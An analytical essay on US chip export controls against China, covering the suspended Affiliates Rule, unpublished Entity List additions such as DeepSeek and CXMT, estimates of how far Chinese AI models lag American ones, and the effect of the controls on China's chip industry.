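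Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was also Washington's chief negotiator with Beijing, announced the suspension in a television interview on the day of the Busan meeting. ArentFox Schiff noted that the news did not come from BIS, which had written the rule. A year later, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, so the officials who manage relations with China seem to have taken over some of BIS's most important decisions.

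BIS removed one Chinese entity from the Entity List on the day the suspension began. BIS (2025) said a review of further information had found no significant risk, and it did not mention the truce.

### The rule's status since 9 November 2026

The Affiliates Rule is still suspended. The two governments extended the truce in September 2026. On 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice that moves the end date to 10 January 2027, when the truce also expires. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES treated the extension as a respite for both sides in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

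China took matching steps on 9 November. It suspended two bans dating from April 2025 for another two months. One is a trade and investment ban on 11 American entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026), and the other is a ban on sending dual-use goods to 16 American entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). MOFCOM said both extensions carried out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks.

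Beijing's suspension of these two measures is more limited than Washington's suspension of its own. Chinese companies still have to apply for permission to deal with the American entities, and the authorities decide which applications to approve. By contrast, an unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List can now buy ordinary American goods without a licence.

If BIS does nothing before the deadline, the licence requirements will return automatically, as they would have at the end of the first suspension, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. This makes longer contracts risky, because an American company that signs an order with a listed firm's subsidiary in December can't be sure it will be allowed to deliver in February. BIS might also bring back a different version of the rule, since it has said it will consider public comments on the original in future rulemaking.

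### The listings that Commerce did not publish

On 16 June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. DeepSeek and CXMT had been approved in 2025. The Commerce Department had not published any of the entries, and no deadline required it to.

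At least 75 of the companies were Chinese and worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models, according to one of Reuters' sources. Several others had supplied Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025. The government had also identified dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to universities, and had considered listing makers of drones and robot dogs for the Chinese military. It is less clear how many of those the committee had approved.

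BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025. The last batch before the pause, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), contained 29 entries, 19 of them in China. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the gap, then eight months long, was the longest in more than a decade. He compared the list to whack-a-mole, in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles", because companies can reappear under new names.

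Several anonymous sources familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions. Part of their account can be checked in the Federal Register, which publishes additions to the list and had published none. When asked about the lack of additions, BIS said only that it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

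Lack of staff is a weaker explanation. BIS had lost many licensing officers, and Reuters reported that it was more broadly unable to produce new rules, such as a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. But the committee had already done the difficult work on these companies. Listing a company requires only a brief published notice, and BIS published a complicated rule on H200 sales during the same months.

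### The case against DeepSeek

The government has not published its grounds for approving the listing. The best guide to them comes from a senior State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025. The official said DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get advanced American chips illegally, and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and defence industry.

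Those mentions are weaker evidence than they sound, because DeepSeek's main models are open-weight and a Chinese army unit can download and run one without the company's help. Evidence that DeepSeek staff had worked for the military would be much stronger, and the official did claim that the company had helped willingly. The allegation about shell companies is more specific, but Nvidia replied at the time that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips.

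Distillation may also have counted against the company. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. The more detailed accusations that OpenAI and Anthropic made in February 2026 came too late to influence the committee.

DeepSeek did not answer the official's allegations in 2025, and Reuters could not reach it or CXMT for comment in June 2026. But Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the Entity List, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

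The allegations would probably meet the low standard of proof for a listing, but they would not convince an outsider that DeepSeek had broken American law.

### What the delay cost

The delay probably made only a modest difference to DeepSeek. Zhipu kept releasing better models after BIS listed it, and DeepSeek already needed a licence for the best American chips. But a listing would have ruled out H200s under the January 2026 rule. Reuters reported that month that Beijing had conditionally cleared DeepSeek to buy H200s, so it had some prospect of getting them. DeepSeek was not among the main buyers in the licence records that Congress published in November.

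CXMT had more to lose from a listing, because a memory factory depends on hundreds of complex machines, many of them American, and needs spare parts and visits from the makers' engineers for years after it opens. A listing would have required licences for nearly all of this, so the delay let American companies keep selling to CXMT wherever the existing chipmaking controls allowed it.

The drone suppliers may be the most serious omission. An American parts dealer already knows to be careful with DeepSeek but may know nothing about a small trading company in Shenzhen that sends motors to Russia. The Entity List is how the government would warn the dealer. One of Reuters' sources made this point about the lesser-known companies.

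BIS could have warned some suppliers privately with "is informed" letters, which would have achieved much of what a listing would, with less diplomatic trouble. But these letters bind only the suppliers that receive them, so they work poorly against a buyer that can easily find another dealer.

### Did Washington make a good bargain?

The delay is defensible. China's October 2025 controls could have slowed production of advanced chips in Taiwan and cars in Europe, and Beijing has kept the broadest of them suspended for more than a year. Washington can still publish the withheld entries on any working day, and the most famous, DeepSeek's, would have done limited damage. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University in China, told Global Times that the reported pause was "a positive signal" for relations.

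The published terms of the truce covered the Affiliates Rule and did not require Washington to stop listing companies. Pausing new listings was an extra concession, and Beijing does not seem to have given anything in return. Six days after Reuters' report, MOFCOM put ten American entities on its export control list in response to the Pentagon's blacklist. An unpublished listing is also useful in negotiations only if the other side expects it to be published, and after eight months without a single addition, Beijing had less reason to expect that.

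It may be more accurate to say that China deterred the listings. Kessler's reported fear of escalation is direct evidence for this, and he had reason to be afraid. Beijing's mineral ban of December 2024 followed a large batch of listings, and its rare-earth controls followed the Affiliates Rule. Both American measures hit many Chinese companies at once.

Beijing has reacted much more mildly to measures against one company or a few. When the order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies became public in October 2026, MOFCOM called for its withdrawal and asked Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue. It reserved its threat of "all necessary measures" for actions that cause "substantive harm", according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026). Washington could therefore probably have listed DeepSeek alone without losing access to rare earths. Publishing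 more than 100 names in one day would be much riskier, and the backlog grows while BIS waits. Releasing the names in small groups would reduce the risk, though each group could still start a new dispute.

Despite its fear of Beijing, Washington put Alibaba and Baidu on the Pentagon's blacklist during 2026, sanctioned companies over stolen Google secrets and restricted the rental of chips abroad. The rental rule threatens Chinese developers far more than a listing of DeepSeek would have. China's threats seem to have protected companies mainly from the Entity List, which BIS runs and had twice used just before a mineral crisis.

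Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, objected to the whole approach, telling Reuters that the gap showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". The administration could answer that rare earths are a security matter too, since missiles and fighter jets contain them, but this is only partly convincing because China never suspended its ban on dual-use exports to American military users. The truce has helped carmakers and electronics companies more than weapons makers. Kurland's criticism is strongest for the companies that supplied Russian drones, because they had little to do with the AI competition and the government had already decided they were a risk.

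### The November listings outside China

BIS resumed listing companies over chip diversion on 23 November 2026, days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Megaspeed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, it had to name Megaspeed's companies in the three countries one by one.

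The timing is consistent with prudent bargaining. The administration waited until after the summit, then listed companies outside China, which was less likely to upset the truce. The listings also showed Beijing that Washington was still using the Entity List, which makes the unpublished entries slightly more useful in negotiations.

The listings only partly support the deterrence explanation. BIS listed Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit, so China did not protect every Chinese-owned business. But none of the seven listed entities is in China itself, where Kessler was reportedly most reluctant to act. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and plans to contest the listing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*.

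DeepSeek is an awkward case for Kurland's side. The State Department official had accused it of using South-East Asian shell companies to get American chips, which is close to what BIS feared from the seven firms, yet BIS listed them and not DeepSeek. Domestic politics may explain part of the difference. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, connected the listings with the uproar over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, and Morrison Foerster noted that observers already expected Congress to examine the administration's record on diversion closely. No comparable scandal was forcing BIS to act on DeepSeek.

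Deterrence probably best explains why the pause began, since the pause followed so soon after the rare-earth crisis. It is a weaker explanation for why the pause continued in late 2026, when Washington had taken harsher steps against Chinese AI and Beijing had responded mostly with words. By then the administration could probably have listed DeepSeek without serious consequences, but it would have gained little. It had a much better reason to publish the drone suppliers' names.

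## Have the restrictions slowed China's leading AI models?

The restrictions have probably slowed China's leading AI models by a few months so far, though nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of other causes. The best evidence is what Chinese developers say about their shortage of computing power. Comparisons of American and Chinese models are less useful, because Chinese developers would probably be somewhat behind even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

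### How a chip shortage could slow a model

Supporters of the controls argue that the rules leave Chinese developers with less computing power, so they train for less time, test fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. As a result, supporters say, Chinese models come out later or weaker than they would without the controls.

Testing ideas takes more computing power than outsiders tend to assume. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing the year before, with less than half going to the final training runs of its released models. DeepSeek said its figures for training V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. A developer with 2,000 chips might therefore be able to repeat a known method but struggle to develop a new one.

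Serving customers matters because they help pay for the next model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open-weight models closely, treats the long-term contest as mainly economic because revenue attracts further investment.

Each step could fail separately:

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules reduce available computing power | Developers lose contracts or can't meet demand | Rented, licensed or smuggled chips fill the gap |
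| Less computing power reduces training, research and service | Smaller training runs and fewer experiments | Better methods get the same work from fewer chips |
| Less of this work delays or weakens models | The developers that lose most chips fall furthest behind | Exposed and unexposed developers keep the same pace |

Economists have found reasonable ways to study the first step. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with suppliers that had no such customers. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some the controls did not target, and together lost about $130 billion in market value.

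That design is hard to apply to AI models. The chip rules affect every Chinese developer at once, so there is no unaffected Chinese group for comparison. Each developer also releases only a few major models a year.

### Each country's share of computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI computing clusters around the world. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent.

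The count covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose clusters of restricted chips. It also assigned chips to the country where they were located, so the chips that ByteDance rents in Norway would add to Norway's share. Chinese companies could therefore probably use more than 15 per cent.

Money explains part of the difference. Ganglani (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) at Tencent and 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) at Alibaba. Amazon alone had told investors to expect about $200 billion for the year, an average of $50 billion a quarter, though that also covers warehouses. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, but even then they seem unlikely to match American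 companies.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared several policies on chip exports to China in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). For each policy, it projected how many AI chips the two countries would obtain from 2026 production and multiplied the numbers by the chips' performance. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain more than 20 times as much new computing power as China. With unrestricted sales of chips from the H200's generation, it would gain less than seven times as much.

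This forecast was about chips and did not model how good Chinese AI would become. Neither extreme has happened, since Washington approved a large number of H200s but Beijing let in few of them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to set a new high on the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

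The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in spring 2026, on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, so it isn't impartial, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

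The same model looks much closer on other tests. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* looked up when a closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap in the series. The largest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, which may also end up in its training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI also relied partly on private testing, and its results for V4 were worse than DeepSeek's own.

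Even the trend depends on the method. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, just one month after the gap in yaroslavvb's series was widest. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* falls between the two. It scored V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 on a combined scale, which would put V3 roughly seven months behind, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

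Since then, most measures of the best open-weight models have pointed to a lag of three to five months. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025, and its average for 2026, as of May, was four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimated that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones.

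The most recent comparison is by Sebastian Raschka, an American machine-learning researcher. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) also measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models already had. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy any chip it wants and has far more computing power than Moonshot, yet it published the weaker open model, though it may not have put its best work into Ergo.

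| Date | Method | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | Chinese and American | 7 months |
| December 2024 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis scores | DeepSeek V3 and closed models | 9.8 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's index | Open-weight models and the best models | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's index | Open-weight and closed | 4 months |
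| Spring 2026 | CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | about 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 2.2 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, length of tasks | Open-weight and closed | 4.4 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka, benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 3.1 months |

Most of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. Nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but so are some strong closed ones, such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. All the methods also leave out unreleased models.

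Raschka still found a gap of about three months on 3 December 2026, though some observers had expected it to close by now. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* had extended the trend on one index and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on that date. An average of 18 benchmarks, which showed a steady lag of just under five months, proved the better guide.

Mozilla's figures can be extrapolated in a similar way. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open models' lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long. For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to count on it.

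### Why the size of the gap doesn't settle the matter

The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the leading models are improving faster. The best score on Epoch's index has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Seven months of progress now raises the score about as much as 13 months did earlier. Chinese developers who stay seven months behind are therefore improving much faster than they used to, but their models trail the leaders' by a wider margin.

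Percentage gaps between models' scores are also hard to interpret, because a small difference can still mean several months of work or a large difference on the hardest tasks. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. The index's 2025 edition showed the gap falling from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

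A simple model shows how large a lag we might expect from computing power alone. Suppose two countries use equally good methods and both increase their "effective compute", meaning the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently they use it. The follower then reaches the leader's level after:

lag in years = ln(ratio of their computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Together these give growth of about 4.5 × 2.8 = 12.7 times a year. With the five-to-one ratio from the count of clusters:

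ln(5) ÷ ln(12.7) = 1.61 ÷ 2.54 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months

This is close to Epoch's observed average, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run and Chinese developers also learn from American work. By the same calculation, halving a country's computing power adds ln(2) ÷ 2.54 = 0.27 years, or a little over three months, to its lag, however far behind it already is. If the controls have halved China's computing power, we should expect a delay of months, so a gap of seven months wouldn't prove that they had failed.

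The gap between leading American and Chinese models can be narrow even if the controls are effective. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up. They can also narrow the gap by copying published methods, distilling American models or training on American chips abroad.

A wide gap between American and Chinese models wouldn't prove that the chip controls had slowed China, because Chinese companies were behind before the controls began. Huawei announced PanGu-α, its counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, in April 2021, almost a year after GPT-3. American developers also have more capital, and the best ones attract researchers from all over the world, many of them Chinese. Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China's models today with the models the same companies would have built with unrestricted access to chips, and nobody can observe those.

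### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because Chinese methods and data were less efficient. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation.

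At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research on its next generation of models, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

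Tencent was even more direct in August 2026, three months before the remote access rule. Its cloud chief, Dowson Tong, wrote in an internal magazine that a serious company-wide shortage of computing power had held up model training and product development, according to National Business Daily. He was responding to critics who thought the company was slow at AI. He did not blame Washington for the shortage, and other factors may also have contributed. Beijing was keeping most H200s out of the mainland, and Tencent had spent only about 13 billion yuan on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2025, less than a sixth of what it spent a year later.

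BIS announced the rule two days before Tencent released its results. According to TMTPost, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that limits now affected both rented and owned computing power and that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would probably take longer. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to Ganglani.

Weixi Zhibei (2026), in *Xiaowei Reaches 30 Million Daily Users*, a commentary on the results, adds that Tencent had given up some computing contracts it had already paid for. Prepayments in the third quarter reduced Tencent's free cash flow by 86 billion yuan, from 16.9 billion to minus 69.1 billion, and much of that money seems to have been for computing power. Giving up paid contracts is fairly strong evidence that the rule has reduced Tencent's supply of computing power.

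Tencent expects little trouble running finished models. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said this work could use a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent also rents computing power to other companies, which contributed to a 35 per cent rise in cloud revenue. The rentals suggest that Tencent's shortage of chips for training partly reflects its choice of which business to put first, although the chips it rents out may not be the kind it needs for training.

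Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was less pessimistic. He said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen, though he expected it to affect next year's products and services. He also said Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models. Wu had a good reason to praise the chips, because Alibaba plans to sell shares in its chip division. Tencent's managers have faced complaints about slow progress, so they had a reason to emphasize a cause outside their control.

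### The delays reported in November 2026

On 26 November Reuters reported delays at Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not, according to the version in The Business Times. One source attributed the delay partly to American developers' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

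Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had also slowed Moonshot's distillation work, and it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to a source cited in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Moonshot was more exposed to the rule than Z.ai because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. It expected that losing access to those chips completely would lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 instead of early 2027.

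Only some of this has happened:

| Reported delay | Has it happened? | Reported cause | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November target | Yes | Partly company safeguards | Anonymous sources |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Forecast | The remote access rule | One anonymous source |
| Moonshot's work slowed | Yes | Company safeguards | One anonymous source |
| Moonshot's release interval doubles | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing power | The remote access rule | Anonymous sources |
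| Tencent's next Hunyuan model takes longer | Forecast | The remote access rule | Martin Lau, publicly |

The remote access rule took effect just a week before the report, and existing customers can generally keep their rented chips until February, so the rule can hardly have caused most of a delay in November. Older limits on chip purchases may have contributed, but the sources attributed the delays that had already occurred mainly to action by American companies.

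Some coverage did not separate forecasts from what had already happened. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who attributed delayed models to the chip restrictions. That is a reasonable reading of Tencent's forecast, but not of what had happened at Z.ai. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also looked ahead, raising the possibility that Chinese models would end up as much as nine months behind.

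The sources may also have had their own motives. Someone at Z.ai might prefer to blame American restrictions for a late model, and someone who wants tighter controls would welcome evidence that they work. Large models also often run late for ordinary reasons.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The model has about 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the delay to GLM-5.5 has set Z.ai back less than the missed date suggests.

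The next few months should provide a better test. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends on data centres rented from foreign companies. If the rule matters as much as forecast, Moonshot should fall further behind its previous schedule than Z.ai does behind its own. Tencent also released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026, according to Phoenix Technology, so a six-month wait for the next one would be hard to dismiss as normal variation.

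### Strong models built under the controls

Chinese developers have released good models at a fast pace since the chip controls began. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases. Only one of the seven releases from February 2023 to July 2024 was Chinese, compared with 10 of the next 11, up to August 2026.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the most impressive of these when it appeared. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but K3 also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind those two American models. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro.

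These models are good evidence that the controls have not stopped China, but weaker evidence that China can do without American chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. K3 therefore shows what a Chinese developer could do with access to those chips, which the remote access rule is meant to cut off.

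Lambert, quoted in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, found it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled away from open ones, given how much more computing power their developers had for training and research. He still thought closed models were often more robust and useful than open models with similar benchmark scores. This suggests that benchmarks somewhat understate how far open models lag in practice.

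Efficiency gains explain much of China's progress. Zhipu's cheaper text generation is one example, and Lau told analysts that Tencent was getting more from its computing power every year. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 per cent as much. Price doesn't directly measure the computing power used, because a company can sell at a loss to win customers, as Zhipu has.

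Better methods also help the leading developers, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). When a new method halves the computing power needed for a task, a smaller developer can do the task sooner, but a larger developer can use the same method on more chips to do something nobody could do before. More efficient methods therefore help Chinese developers reach a given ability sooner without necessarily putting them ahead.

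Developers with few chips may also gain less from a new method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retrained small models with important innovations removed one at a time and found that most of the historical gains did not appear at that size. They concluded that many of the improvements depend on scale.

Chinese developers have made up for much of their chip shortage, but probably not all of it. Executives at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have all complained about the shortage, which suggests that it had some effect. Tencent was complaining before the latest rule, so it wasn't simply using that rule as an excuse. The delay to Chinese models up to November 2026 was more likely a few months than a year, but it could grow if BIS enforces the latest rule well.

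### Would a longer lead make American developers more careful?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully without losing their lead. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want chip controls. It competes with Chinese models around the world, it does not sell to Chinese companies, and fewer Chinese orders could leave more chips for American buyers.

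Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, two teams race to build powerful AI, and each chooses how much of its advantage to give up for safety, which runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). "Enmity" also runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind if its rival wins safely, to 1, where it minds that as much as a disaster.

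Suppose both teams know how far ahead the leader is. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* minus the lead. Winning that way is worth about *s* − lead to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The follower stops trying to overtake when the two are equal, so the leader can afford:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

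In a simplified version of Amodei's argument, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. If the lead grows to 0.45 and nothing else changes, safety rises to 0.75.

The model assumes a single leader, but the United States has several leading developers. In July 2026, the two models ahead of Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete fiercely with each other. If Anthropic delayed a model by four months for safety work, it might stay ahead of Moonshot but would risk losing customers to OpenAI. A lead over China therefore gives American developers room for caution only if they agree to use it that way or their government requires them to.

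Past behaviour fits this fairly well. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, when it was ahead of every competitor, American or Chinese. In December 2024, Chinese models were still many months behind by some measures, but OpenAI and Google were announcing rival models within days of each other.

There is some evidence that a shrinking lead makes developers hurry. When DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and said his company would bring some releases forward. So Amodei may be right that a close Chinese rival adds to the pressure on American developers, even if they wouldn't slow down without one.

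### Do the controls intensify the race?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a former executive at the electronics company HTC, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that export controls feed a contest in which each country sees the other's progress as its own loss and cooperation on safety becomes harder. Triolo's firm, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, advises multinational companies, some of which would benefit from easier trade with China.

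Among critics of the controls, Nvidia has the most obvious interest, since every restriction costs it sales. But its CEO, Jensen Huang, argues mainly that the controls are a poor way to win the AI race.

Amodei's claim and Graylin and Triolo's can both be true in the Armstrong model, because controls may lengthen the lead but also increase enmity. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.45 while enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the safety level stays at 0.5. The controls make competitors more careful only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does, and nobody has a good way to measure enmity between governments, let alone between companies.

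Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, which called for both fewer rules on American developers and stricter enforcement of chip controls. The desire to beat China plainly produced both, so their appearing together doesn't show that the controls caused the rest of the plan.

American developers would probably be racing even without chip controls, because the first company with a much better model can expect enormous revenue. The controls could still make things worse by giving developers a patriotic argument against regulation at home. Anyone who supports the controls for safety reasons should therefore also say what American developers must do with the extra months, since Amodei's buffer adds little safety if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use it only to get further ahead.

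## Do the restrictions speed up China's own chip industry?

The restrictions help China's chip industry in some ways and hold it back in others. Blocking sales of American AI chips has given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have had. But the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many good chips those companies can make. So far the limits on production have probably mattered more, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

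### The argument that controls backfire

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known critic of the chip controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He later said it had dropped to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that in December 2026 he was still warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

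A protected market could help Huawei because sales pay for research, manufacturers produce a smaller share of defective chips as they gain experience, and customers find faults and write software. A related argument is that the restrictions reduce Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to another maker's chips takes months of engineering. Developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to do that work, and afterwards they have less reason to return to Nvidia.

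Some officials agree. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in July 2025 that Washington should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for it with a weaker chip. Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" was based on the same idea.

Huang has billions of dollars of sales at stake, and Sacks and Lutnick were defending their own administration's decision to license the H20. Milton Mueller, an American academic who directs the Internet Governance Project, has no such obvious interest. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. Chinese commentators also say that more curbs will only make China more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026), though they want the curbs lifted.

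### The reply

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund of about RMB139 billion in 2014 and a second of about RMB204 billion in 2019. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, set targets for replacing foreign chips. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was making a simple chip of the 7-nanometre generation by July 2022, when TechInsights took one apart.

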